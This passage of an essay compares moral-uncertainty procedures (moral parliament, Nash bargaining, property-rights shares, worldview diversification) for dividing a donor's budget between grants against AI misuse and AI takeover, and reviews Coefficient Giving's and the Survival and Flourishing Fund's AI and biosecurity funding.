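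Procedures sometimes disagree less than this. Rethink Priorities also built a parliament on health care, with equal numbers of delegates for several bioethical views. MEC gave a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects. Maximin, which picks the allocation best for the least satisfied worldview, shifted money toward antiviral drugs. When the delegates could fund only one project, both ranked choice and Borda chose vaccine outreach.

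None of these results shows how to divide money between AI misuse and takeover. The catastrophic-risk projects in the effective altruism parliament were the Cassandra Fund, a pandemic project and an AI project, none of which separates the two dangers. Pandemic defenses also work against natural outbreaks, and a general AI project could address either misuse or takeover. To get an answer, a donor would have to enter her own projects, which the tool allows, and estimate how much of each project's benefit goes to people alive now.

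### Variants of a view

Unlike the favorite-theory rule, a parliament is not supposed to give different answers depending on how finely a person divides her theories. Splitting a view into several versions doesn't change its total number of delegates, so if all the versions agree about a decision, the split makes no difference.

Suppose the donor's 80 present-generation delegates are split evenly among five versions of the view, and each group of 16 favors a slightly different misuse grant. Delegates who expect a lottery have little reason to unite behind one of these grants, because there is an 80% chance that some misuse grant will win. But the option with the most votes actually wins. Without any deals, takeover would win with 20 votes to 16 for each misuse grant. If 20 delegates on each side switched to the safeguard, including four from each present-generation version, the safeguard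 would win with 40 votes to 12 for each misuse grant. The trick that protects the donor from unlikely options can therefore make a large majority lose.

A person also has to decide how much credence each version deserves. Davis gave every version equal credence, so a family of theories gets more delegates the more versions of it the tool includes. He did not present these credences as anyone's considered beliefs, and they are good enough for showing that procedures disagree. But if a donor used them to choose grants, much of the result would depend on which versions the tool's designers had included.

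### Lies and threats

Most voting systems sometimes reward people for misstating their preferences. In a simple lottery, a delegate does best by voting for her favorite option, but once delegates bargain, they have reasons to bluff. At an 80/20 split, the longtermist delegates would benefit from trading their 20 votes for as few as 14, but they could claim to need 31. Rethink Priorities repeats MacAskill's reply that theories are not agents and cannot hide their rankings. Newberry and Ord add that the person using the parliament can stipulate what her delegates know.

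Honest delegates could still make threats. The campaign to delay advanced AI would save as many future lives as the safeguard, but would lead to the loss of 30,000 present ones. If the longtermist delegates threatened to vote for the campaign, the lottery would be worth only 10,000 present lives to the other side, which would then accept the safeguard. Carrying out the threat would be worse for the longtermists than voting for work against takeover, so they would make the threat only to extort a concession.

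Rethink Priorities asks whether a parliament should permit this and how to forbid it. Davis asks whether a theory that demands nearly everything is more like a tough coalition partner or a terrorist. Whoever designs the parliament has to settle such questions in its rules in advance, and those rules affect the result as much as many changes in credence would.

### What could justify one procedure

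Newberry and Ord show that a parliament can reproduce most other methods. If the largest party has absolute power, the parliament chooses what the favorite theory recommends. If delegates score every option honestly and the highest total wins, it chooses the same option as MEC. The idea of a parliament therefore does not settle how to make decisions under moral uncertainty. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that finding the ideal rules may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

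Rethink Priorities mentions a vote among experts on voting methods in which approval voting came first and plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, got no support. One reason is that plurality voting can pick an option that would lose to every rival in a two-way contest. This counts somewhat against the system that Bostrom, Newberry and Ord describe, which ends with a plurality vote, although bargaining before the vote may remove the worst cases.

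Davis thinks the philosophical case for any procedure is weaker evidence than one randomized trial in social science, and people who compare charities carefully rarely trust a single trial. He believes anyone unsure about both moral theories and procedures would probably not strongly favor any of the three causes, and he takes this as a reason to diversify. That is plausible, but combining the results of several procedures requires another procedure. A simple average would give most of the money to whatever most of the listed procedures favor, and a donor could change the result by adding similar procedures to the list.

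In a Q&A about the tool with Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, one team member said that the choice depends on what kind of community people want to be and which democratic ideals should govern it. This makes sense for a foundation or a movement, whose members have a real claim to a share of power. Rethink Priorities likewise finds bargaining more realistic for groups than for individuals. A donor who decides alone wrongs nobody if the longtermist delegates lose every vote, so her reason to use a parliament would have to be that it leads to better choices or is easier to apply. Newberry and Ord suggest that even if MEC is the correct standard, people might come closer to it by imagining a parliament than by attempting the calculation. That seems doubtful for the three grants, because the calculation takes one line and gives everything to takeover, while the parliament gives everything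 to misuse unless the longtermist delegates bargain very hard.

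## Bargaining between moral views over a budget

The delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament can trade votes, but its rules do not settle which side gains more from a trade. Economists' standard answer is a formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for the deal that reasonable bargainers would reach. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this formula to moral views, without any voting.

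### Nash's formula

The fallback point is what each view gets if bargaining fails. A view's gain from a deal is its score for the deal minus its score for the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rule out any deal that leaves a view below its fallback. From the rest, the donor picks the deal that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

where u₁ is the first view's score for the deal, d₁ is its score for the fallback, and p₁ is her credence in it. The second bracket does the same for the second view.

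Ranking deals by the product of each view's gains favors balanced deals. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) gives an example with two equally weighted views. A deal that gives each view 4 units has a product of 16, while a deal that gives them 2 and 6 has a product of 12, although both deals total 8 units.

The formula also prevents swamping. If the future turned out to be a million times larger, every longtermist gain would grow a millionfold. At 20% credence, the product for every possible deal would then grow by the same factor, 1,000,000^0.2, or about 16, so the same deal would still have the largest product. Equivalently, the formula maximizes the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains, and on a logarithmic scale a tenfold increase counts the same whether it starts from ten lives or ten billion.

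### The three grants at 80/20

Suppose first that the donor spends nothing if her two views cannot agree, so both fallbacks are zero. Let m be the share of the $100 million that goes to the misuse grant, with the rest going to the shared safeguard. The product is then

(14,000 + 6,000m)^0.8 × (6 × 10⁹ − 5.8 × 10⁹m)^0.2

It is largest when m is about 0.36, which gives $36 million to the misuse grant, $64 million to the safeguard, and nothing to the takeover grant. The longtermist side does better by asking for safeguard money because the other side loses less. Moving money from misuse to the safeguard means about 1,000 present lives are lost for every billion future lives saved, compared with 2,500 when money moves from the safeguard to takeover.

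This deal saves about 16,200 present lives and 3.9 × 10⁹ future ones. Advocates of the present-generation view could reasonably object, because giving each view its own share of the budget to spend, 80% on misuse and 20% on takeover, would save 16,800 present lives.

If the fallback is that 80/20 split, it also saves about 2.2 × 10⁹ future lives. Both views do better than the fallback when between 47% and 66% of the money goes to misuse work and the rest goes to the safeguard. The longtermist side prefers the lower end of that range and the present-generation side the upper end. With 80% credence in the present-generation view and 20% in the longtermist view, Nash's formula picks the point 80% of the way up the range, which is 62% for misuse work and 38% for the safeguard. That saves about 17,700 present lives and 2.4 × 10⁹ future ones, more of each than the fallback. In effect, the longtermist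 side moves its $20 million from takeover work to the safeguard, and in exchange the present-generation side moves $18 million there from misuse work.

If the donor had only 1% credence in longtermism, the same bargain would put about $1.7 million into the safeguard and the rest into the misuse grant, whereas maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would put everything into the takeover grant. Under the bargain, the takeover grant receives money only if the donor's credence in longtermism is above about 50%.

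### Credences as property

Kaczmarek and colleagues begin with Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a moral theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors soup kitchens in her town. Their intuition is that she should split the money in proportion to her credences, roughly as some large funders already do. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives an example closer to AI. A donor has 60% credence in a utilitarian view that prioritizes existential risks such as unsafe AI, and 40% in a person-affecting view that prioritizes global poverty. MEC and following one's favorite theory would both send everything to existential risk, but Plant would split the money 60/40.

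Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, explains the split by imagining each view as a person who owns a share of the donor's money equal to her credence in that view. The owners can spend their shares as they like, and they can also trade and sign contracts. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop the same idea under the name Moral Marketplace Theory. (The procedure called the Moral Marketplace in Rethink Priorities' tool has the shares but not the trading.)

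Trading matters because simply splitting a budget between moral views can waste money. Suppose Jane is equally torn between two views, each with an owner who spends its share of her budget. One view favors funding fertility treatment, because more happy people make the world better. The other favors contraception, because creating people harms them. If each owner funds its first choice, the two grants cancel out. Both owners think malaria nets are better than nothing, so they agree to spend everything on nets. Plant suggests that an owner with £1,000 might refuse such a deal with an owner who has £1, and accept that the other's spending will cancel out a little of its own. But the richer owner could still agree to put £1 toward the compromise if the other does the same, which would leave both better off.

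Some views permit an act without requiring it. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car, and he mostly believes a common-sense morality on which he may either buy it or give the money to a malaria charity. He also has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give. The owner representing common sense is indifferent between the two, so Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may give everything or only Singer's share. A view that is indifferent between all outcomes causes more trouble for the plain formula. Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that with even a little credence in such a view, the method gives almost no guidance, because the view's gain is zero whatever the donor does, which makes every product zero.

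Lloyd considers whether the urge to split money is only a bias. Investors whose pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, and they do the reverse when offered four stock funds and one bond fund. He replies that his own intuition about moral cases survives reflection much better. Greaves is less persuaded by the urge, because people also feel it when they are unsure only about facts, and bargaining does nothing to satisfy it there. For example, the donor who was certain that future people count, but thought humanity had an 80% chance of dying out soon anyway, has only one moral view, so there is no bargaining and she gives everything to work on AI takeover.

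Lloyd thinks moral doubt differs from empirical doubt. Good and bad luck even out over many rolls of a die, but if longtermism is false, it is false for every grant the donor makes. This is true, but it does not help much with the example, because a donor gets too few chances to prevent a takeover for luck to even out.

In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), participants considered cases where groups of people wanted different things, and they strongly preferred Nash's kind of compromise to maximizing the sum of everyone's satisfaction. But those groups consisted of separate people, who can have a claim to be treated fairly, and it is less clear that a moral theory has such a claim.

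### Counting credence once or twice

In the 62/38 bargain, the donor's credences set both each owner's share of the money and the exponents in the formula. Kaczmarek and colleagues use them only for the shares and give both views the same exponent. The bargain then falls in the middle of the 47% to 66% range, at 56% for misuse and 44% for the safeguard.

They call this difference unimportant for their purposes, but it brings back a problem that the favorite-theory rule also had. Suppose the donor notices that her present-generation view has four versions, each with 20% credence, and that all four agree completely about the grants. With equal exponents, the present-generation side now has four factors and the other side has one, so the bargain moves to 62/38. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's exponents prevent this, since four identical factors with an exponent of 0.2 each are equivalent to one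 with an exponent of 0.8.

Lloyd chooses the acceptable deal that ranks as high as possible for whichever owner ranks it lower. He does not use Nash's formula because it requires every view to treat risk by averaging over possible outcomes, and some moral views are more cautious than that. For the three grants, his rule again gives 56/44, and adding identical versions of a view does not change the result.

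### Choosing the fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that there is a fact about what would happen if bargaining between moral theories failed, as there usually is when companies and unions bargain. They suggest several fallbacks and propose choosing whichever gives sensible results. One is doing nothing. Another is a lottery in which each view's chance of controlling the whole decision equals the donor's credence in it. A third gives every view the worst result it could get from any reasonable option, which in the example would be 4,000 present lives for one side and 2 × 10⁸ future lives for the other.

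| Fallback and exponents | Misuse / safeguard | Present lives saved | Future lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent, credences as exponents | 36% / 64% | 16,200 | 3.9 × 10⁹ |
| Worst reasonable result for each view, credences as exponents | 47% / 53% | 16,800 | 3.3 × 10⁹ |
| Each view spends its share, equal exponents | 56% / 44% | 17,400 | 2.7 × 10⁹ |
| Each view spends its share, credences as exponents | 62% / 38% | 17,700 | 2.4 × 10⁹ |

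None of these bargains funds takeover work directly, but the safeguard's share ranges from $38 million to $64 million, even though the assumptions about AI and the donor's moral beliefs are the same in every row.

Lloyd and his coauthors think the idea of ownership settles the matter. If each view owns a share of the money, then the fallback is whatever the owners would do with their shares. This is at least a reason, whereas choosing the fallback for its results assumes that the donor already knows which results are sensible. Lloyd also has an argument against the lottery. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a view that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations. The health view dislikes gambles so much that a certain 36% of the budget seems as good to it as a 60% chance of all of it. With the lottery as the fallback, it ends up with only about half the money. If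 it simply owned 60%, it would keep 60%. (In the three-grant example, both views care only about expected lives, so the lottery and the split come to the same thing.)

With some fallbacks, bargaining can still lead to fanaticism, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge. If failure to agree would kill 10 million people now and leave the future unchanged, the present-generation side would gain so much from any deal that the difference between saving 4,000 and 20,000 lives would hardly matter to it. The formula would then give the whole budget to work on takeover, even with 1% credence in longtermism.

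### Grants nobody chooses

One condition behind Nash's formula is that removing an option nobody would have chosen should not change the deal. This seems to be an advantage over variance voting, where including a campaign to delay AI as an option could change how the money is divided even if the campaign gets none of it. But the condition applies only if removing the option leaves the fallback unchanged.

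Suppose the fallback is the worst result for each view, and the donor adds the delay campaign as an option, which would result in 30,000 deaths in the present generation. The present-generation view's fallback drops to −30,000, and the bargain changes from a 47/53 split to giving everything to the safeguard. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt can prevent this by ignoring any option that is worse than another option on at least one view and better on none. This rules out the campaign, because it is worse than the safeguard in this way. They note that the same fix could work for variance voting.

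Making the owners' shares the fallback avoids this problem but not a related one. Suppose a grant to speed up medical AI would, if given the whole $100 million, save 21,000 present lives but raise the chance of a takeover by 1 in 2 million, losing 5 billion future lives. The present-generation owner would spend its $80 million on this grant if bargaining failed. The fallback would then save 17,600 present lives and lose 2 billion future lives, and the bargain would give all $100 million to misuse. The longtermist owner would in effect give up its $20 million in exchange for a promise not to speed up AI.

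The parliament had a similar problem with threats, but its delegates would have had to threaten something they did not want. Here the present-generation owner prefers the medical grant, so requiring honesty would not help. Property law usually limits the harm owners can do to each other, and a donor using this method would need to decide which harms to rule out.

### Choices that cannot be divided

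Splitting the budget doesn't help with a choice that must go one way or the other. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes a man named George in front of it, and she has 10% credence in a theory on which she should push him. Lloyd and his coauthors give each view a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to her credence in that view, much as in proportional chances voting. The ticket holders may sign contracts before the draw, but here they have nothing to trade, so George has a 10% chance of dying.

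Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about randomizing. One of them finds it plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which she does whatever the lottery was most likely to select, and George is safe. If the donor in the three-grant example had to give the whole $100 million to one grant, the owners would agree on a lottery with a 62% chance for misuse and 38% for the safeguard. Under the second version, misuse would get everything, and the longtermist owner would gain nothing from bargaining. But if the money came in ten blocks of $10 million, six could go to misuse and four to the safeguard, and both views would do better than under the fallback.

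Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see a deeper problem. With constant returns, the formula ranks splitting $100 million 62/38 equally with tossing a weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it, because both save the same expected number of lives. Most people who want to split their donations would not be equally happy with the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a sign that MEC handles such cases better. In their view, either returns are not constant, in which case MEC can recommend splitting too, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause. Lloyd is less sure that the coin toss is a problem.

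Defenders of MEC often appeal to Jackson cases, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which the best choice is one the person knows is not ideal. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flood that has trapped 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, and half-blocking both kills all the animals. The person deciding thinks two moral views are equally likely to be right, one on which all these animals count the same and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

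The owners would do better than a literal split, which would half-block both shafts. A fair lottery between their favorite shafts is worth 15 giraffe lives on the first view and 7.5 on the second, while blocking neither is worth 18 and 9, so they agree to block neither. (Kaczmarek and colleagues put the last two figures at 16 and 8, which do not match the number of animals but lead to the same deal.) If a giraffe counts the same on both views, MEC also recommends blocking neither. Likewise, the doctor who was unsure whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts would split the dose under either method. These cases are good evidence against following a favorite theory, but they do not favor MEC over bargaining.

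### One decision or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection concerns what counts as a single decision. They imagine Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally torn between utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense view, on which not killing matters much more. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she should follow the common-sense view on killing and utilitarianism on the donation. She then lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both views.

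The same thing happens with the grants. Suppose the donor has a second $100 million, which she can spend on bednets that would save 25,000 present lives or on refuges that would save a billion future ones. If each view's fallback is to spend its own share, separate bargains would split the first budget 62/38, as before, and the second 80/20 between bednets and refuges. This would save 37,700 present lives and 2.6 × 10⁹ future ones. In a joint bargain, the longtermist owner would give up the refuges in return for more spending on the safeguard. The second budget would all go to bednets, and the first would be split 43/57 between misuse and the safeguard. This would save 41,600 present lives and 3.5 × 10⁹ future ones, a large improvement according to both views.

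MEC does not have this problem when scores from different decisions add up, since choosing the best option in each decision also gives the best total. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right bundle contains all the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both choices together, so she should. Nobody can decide now on everything they will do for the rest of their life, so they need not try. This works well for Jenny, but a foundation can decide on a budget for one year or for ten, and under this rule it should presumably bargain over the longest plan it can manage. A bargain over three grants alone would then be only provisional.

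Lloyd's owners can also make contracts about future decisions, but if the donor's credences change, she should do what the owners would have agreed to if she had always had her present credences and evidence. This is reasonable, but it leaves the method open to Gustafsson's objection about the philosophy paper. Once the paper had raised her credence in one view to 60%, bargaining would split her money 60/40 between that view's specialized grant and the compromise. Before the paper appears, this plan has an expected score of 3.64 on each view, compared with 4 for always choosing the compromise.

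### Real differences in stakes

The result of bargaining still depends on how much a decision matters under a view compared with other decisions, which is why bargaining over the two budgets together worked better. But it doesn't depend on whether everything matters more under one view than under another. As with variance voting, the result would be the same if each grant saved only a thousandth as many present lives.

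Lloyd himself raises the objection that his method does not respond when a donor moves her credence from a theory to a version that multiplies all its values by a hundred. He answers that nobody can compare units of value between theories, so his method misses no real difference. MacAskill and colleagues think the comparison is obvious when two versions of utilitarianism agree about humans and disagree only about whether animals count. Lloyd does not find this obvious. One could equally say that a human life matters more on the version where only humans count. Similarly, a donor could say that a present life matters more on the view that only the present generation counts.

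Lloyd admits that he has no conclusive argument, and ignoring the stakes requires a very strong conclusion. At 20% credence in longtermism, MEC favors work on takeover even if a present life counts tens of thousands of times as much on the present-generation view as on the longtermist one. To ignore the stakes, the donor therefore has to believe that no exchange rate between the two views is better than any other, including one on which a life saved now counts a million times as much if future people do not matter. Being unsure of the exact rate is not enough.

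In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred one version of MEC to bargaining, mainly because of the coin toss and the problem of separate decisions. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), the published version of their paper, calls the choice between MEC and bargaining an open question. But the version of MEC they have in mind rescales the theories first, as variance voting does, so like bargaining it ignores how the theories' stakes compare. A donor who is confident that a life counts the same on both of her views has a reason to reject both methods and give the $100 million to work on preventing takeover.

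## Worldview diversification at Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Under worldview diversification, a funder divides its money among several worldviews and spends each share by that worldview's own standards. This is simpler than working out a full bargain between moral views for every budget, which few foundations could do. Open Philanthropy has written more about the method than any other funder. In November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, a name it thought better suited to its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its largest partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

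The strictest version gives each worldview a share of the budget equal to one's credence in it. In the three-grant example, this credence-weighted split is the same one used as the fallback point for bargaining, with $80 million for misuse, $20 million for takeover and nothing for the safeguard. The shares don't depend on the stakes, so a donor with 1% credence in longtermism would give takeover $1 million however many people the future held.

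Open Philanthropy never adopted a rule this exact, and its reasons for diversifying support one only in part.

### Karnofsky's case

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out those reasons in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), which starts by comparing people with chickens. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity saved a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns to get companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens spared about 200 hens per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, or 10,000 times as many years as the malaria charity. Someone who counts a hen's year as 1% of a human's should still value the campaigns 100 times as much per dollar, and someone who thinks hens don't matter should give the campaigns nothing. Only a narrow range of weights would make the two causes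 about equally good.

This looks like a reason to put everything behind the best worldview, and Karnofsky took that option seriously. Investors diversify because losing everything is much worse for them than doubling their money is good. A foundation has no similar reason to avoid the risk of accomplishing nothing, so it can bet on whatever has the highest expected value.

Karnofsky first replied that a list of probabilities does not fully capture the uncertainty. A worldview mixes moral doubts with doubts about facts and methods, including how far to trust expected-value calculations at all. He found it too rigid to hold, as some people do, that work on the far future is the best bet even if there is a 99% chance that the arguments for it are mistaken. He thought that further reflection could make any of several worldviews look best, and he tended to see them as "in the same ballpark" of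 expected value. He admitted that he could not model this kind of uncertainty formally, but much of his case depends on it, because a donor who accepts the numbers in the three-grant example does not think the options are in the same ballpark.

Karnofsky also thought that returns diminish quickly, guessing that in fields such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and a tenth of the money would do 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Splitting the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while putting it all into the best one does 2 × 5 = 10. But if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, putting everything into it would do more good than an even split. He accepted that the argument fails when one worldview's opportunities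 are better by orders of magnitude.

Suppose, following his guess about returns, that each of the three grants has the benefits listed in the example if it gets the whole $100 million, and does half as much good with a tenth of the money. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), a donor with 20% credence in longtermism would then give about $67 million to takeover, $32 million to the safeguard and $250,000 to misuse. She would diversify, but mostly between the two grants that do the most for future people, so diminishing returns alone would give the present-generation view almost no influence.

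Karnofsky's argument from fairness does not depend on a common unit of value. He imagined people with different values negotiating before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever becomes far richer than the others will put some of the money into each person's favorite cause. With ten people and his guess about returns, the agreement reduces the good the rich person does for her own cause from 2 units to 1. But each person has only a 1-in-10 chance of being rich, so the agreement raises what each cause can expect from an average of 0.2 units to a certain 1 unit.

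The gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. If returns are constant, as in the three-grant example, two people who each have an even chance of controlling the $100 million gain nothing on average by agreeing to split it. They would do better by agreeing that whoever gets the money will fund the shared safeguard, which saves more present and future lives than an even split. The fairness argument therefore supports giving weight to each view, but doesn't always support separate grants for each.

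The rest of Karnofsky's case was practical. Hiring specialists and getting to know a field takes years, so a funder that already works in several can shift quickly if it changes its mind. It can also advise donors who disagree with one another. And it learns more about its own judgment, because a funder whose bets are all long shots in one field may never have a success, even if every bet was sensible. These benefits apply to an organization with staff and a public reputation. Karnofsky did not think diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000.

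### The 2018 plan for separate budgets

In early 2018, Open Philanthropy published a tentative plan to divide its capital into "buckets," each with its own standards for grants. Open Philanthropy would judge grants from a long-term bucket by how much they improved the odds of a good future for civilization, and grants from near-term buckets by how much they helped people, or people and animals, over a shorter period.

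The plan uses an example about chickens to show how much depends on the choice of a common unit. Suppose a funder is unsure whether a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human or for nothing. If it measures everything in human lives, even a modest credence in the first view makes work for chickens look far better. If it measures everything in chicken lives, work for humans looks better, because a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other. The choice of unit matters in the same way for future people. A donor who holds the value of a present life constant across her two views gets the longtermist result. If she holds the value of a future life constant, and her other view gives future people almost no weight compared with present ones, a present life becomes so valuable on that view that she prioritizes misuse. Open Philanthropy found the human unit more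 natural in the chicken case but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

A second worry was about using an expected-value calculation to settle the matter. Many people resist longtermism because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculative numbers. The calculation's result depends mostly on a speculative number, so relying on it assumes that their distrust is mistaken.

Open Philanthropy also defended the plan with what it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. Suppose a funder has $100 million and values a year of a chicken's life at 0.5% of a human year. Reforms for caged hens do as much good per dollar as 5 years of human life, and ordinary global health work buys one human year for $500. The funder finds a treatment for a rare disease that would provide 2 million human years for $1 million. This is 1,000 times better than its usual health grants but less than half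 as good as the hen reforms, so a strict maximizer would turn it down. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it, since doing so would take only $1 million from ordinary work on hens.

The natural starting point for dividing the money was credence, which Open Philanthropy suggested measuring as the probability that one would endorse a worldview after extensive reflection. But it also wanted to take stakes into account. In its illustration, two worldviews had credences of 80% and 20%, as in the three-grant example, and the less likely one had opportunities 1,000 times as good. Open Philanthropy expected to give such a worldview more than 20% of the money, though less than MEC would. For the donor with three grants, a compromise halfway between dividing by credence and following MEC would raise the takeover grant from $20 million to $60 million. The plan had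 no rule for choosing a point between the two methods.

Open Philanthropy also considered deals between worldviews, a looser version of formal bargaining. For example, the long-term bucket might get more money if the risk of civilization's collapse turned out higher than expected, and less if it turned out lower.

The plan tentatively allocated at least half of all capital to long-term work and about 10% to "straightforward charity," mainly GiveWell's recommendations. Its main author still leaned against giving great weight to people who might never exist. But he thought there was well over a 10% chance that he would eventually consider preventing extinction worth at least a trillion times more than the present lives it saved. Under MEC, even a 10% chance of that would determine how the whole budget was spent.

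The near-term worldview in this plan differs somewhat from the present-generation view. One version counts only benefits that people could observe within about 50 years. Another counts future generations too, but caps their number at 10 to 100 times the present population. With the lowest cap, 80 billion future people, the takeover grant would save an expected 84,000 lives and the misuse grant 21,600. A donor could therefore hold a near-term worldview in Open Philanthropy's sense and still put takeover first.

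### Coefficient Giving's current practice

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews that now guide its work, focused on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall, without comparing them on a single scale or claiming to have a precise formula. The stakes can therefore have less influence on the division than they could under the 2018 plan. Coefficient Giving's most compelling reason to diversify is incommensurability, the idea that worldviews have no common measure of value, though it admits that this idea is controversial.

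Its grants have grown very quickly. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave these figures:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 85% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 84% |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected for the full year) | Over $150 million (by September) | Not comparable |

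In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, so a single grant can be as large as a year of biosecurity funding.

Spending on people alive today has grown too. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It then committed another $3.5 billion for 2027–2028, bringing the three-year total to $4.5 billion, including $2 billion to expand work on malaria (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

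In the forum thread *Eric Dalva's Quick takes*, Dalva objected to the July increase, arguing that AI safety, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good over ten years. A reply pointed out that the funder had far more to give, so the GiveWell money might not come at the expense of those causes. Coefficient Giving's account of its AI work partly supports this, since the organization names staff time as the main limit on its impact there. As long as staff time is the main limit, taking money from malaria work would do little for AI safety.

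Outsiders cannot infer the organization's moral credences from these sums, because a worldview can get more money when it seems more credible, when it has better projects to fund, or when a donor wants to spend faster. A participant in Dalva's thread asked whether the organization publishes how it divides money among worldviews, and got no answer. According to the same discussion, it now lists only selected grants. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put its total for 2025 at over $1 billion.

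### Which budget pays for misuse and takeover

In the strict split of the three-grant example, the moral views directly determine how much goes to misuse and how much to takeover. At Coefficient Giving they do not, because work on both falls under global catastrophic risk. The 2018 plan already put AI and biosecurity together in the long-term bucket. *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes Coefficient Giving's current funds, one for AI, one for biosecurity, and one for cross-cutting work outside those two. The moral split therefore helps determine the size of the catastrophic-risk budget. How much of it goes to each danger depends on other judgments, such as how likely the disasters are and which projects can use more money.

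If the donor in the example can fund any cause, including bednets, her present-generation budget goes to bednets rather than misuse work. At about $4,000 per life, $80 million of bednets saves 20,000 people, while the same amount of misuse work saves 16,000. Her longtermist budget goes to takeover, so misuse gets nothing, even though she has 80% credence in the view that ranks it above takeover. If she became more doubtful about longtermism, money would move from takeover to bednets, and misuse would still get nothing.

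However, misuse work comes close to qualifying on the present-generation side. Coefficient Giving's current bar for health grants is one year of healthy life per $100. The misuse grant costs $5,000 per present life saved, which just meets that bar if each person saved gains 50 healthy years. If the grant were slightly more cost-effective, the global health budget could fund it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2018 that benefits to the current generation alone might justify some work on catastrophic risk.

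If returns were constant, the 50-to-1 advantage in the example would justify spending a longtermist budget entirely on takeover. In practice, biosecurity got 16% of the 2025 total for AI and biosecurity. If returns diminished as fast as Karnofsky guessed, that share would be right for a funder who thought AI work did a little over three times as much good as biosecurity work at the same level of spending. This inference is rough, since nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving set the budgets by such a formula.

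It is also risky to read the label "AI" as takeover and "biosecurity" as misuse. The AI fund's page, as preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists misuse, accidents and loss of control among the risks it addresses. According to a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, Open Philanthropy gave $37,000 to test a group of human experts on a set of virology questions, so that AI models' scores could be compared with theirs. The purpose was to understand how AI might help someone misuse biology, but the funder classed the grant as work on risks from advanced AI. The AI total also includes security, which in the example helps against both dangers.

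Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work also overlaps with its work on AI. The 2026 call for projects, announced in *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, mentioned both bad actors who use AI to pursue new biological weapons and dangers from increasingly capable AI systems themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* lists mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, alongside viruses engineered with AI tools.

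If a quarter of the 2025 AI grants addressed misuse, total spending on misuse was about $153 million instead of $65 million. The published totals do not show whether the true share is higher or lower.

### A fund that divides money among people

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, relies on a panel of recommenders instead of setting aside budgets for moral views. Each recommender estimates how much good further money would do at each applicant organization, from the first dollars onward, and revises the estimates after discussing them with the others. The funders similarly state how much they value letting each recommender direct more money. Software uses these answers to simulate how the recommenders would spend the budget, and the funders can adjust the result. The design favors projects that at least one recommender is excited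 about over projects that all of them mildly like.

In 2025 the fund allocated $34.33 million to 89 organizations, with about 86% going to AI and 7% to biosecurity. Because many grantees do several kinds of work, AI's share could be anywhere from 82% to 89%. The fund spent more than $11 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity, compared with a little over $5 at Coefficient Giving that year. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million in its next round.

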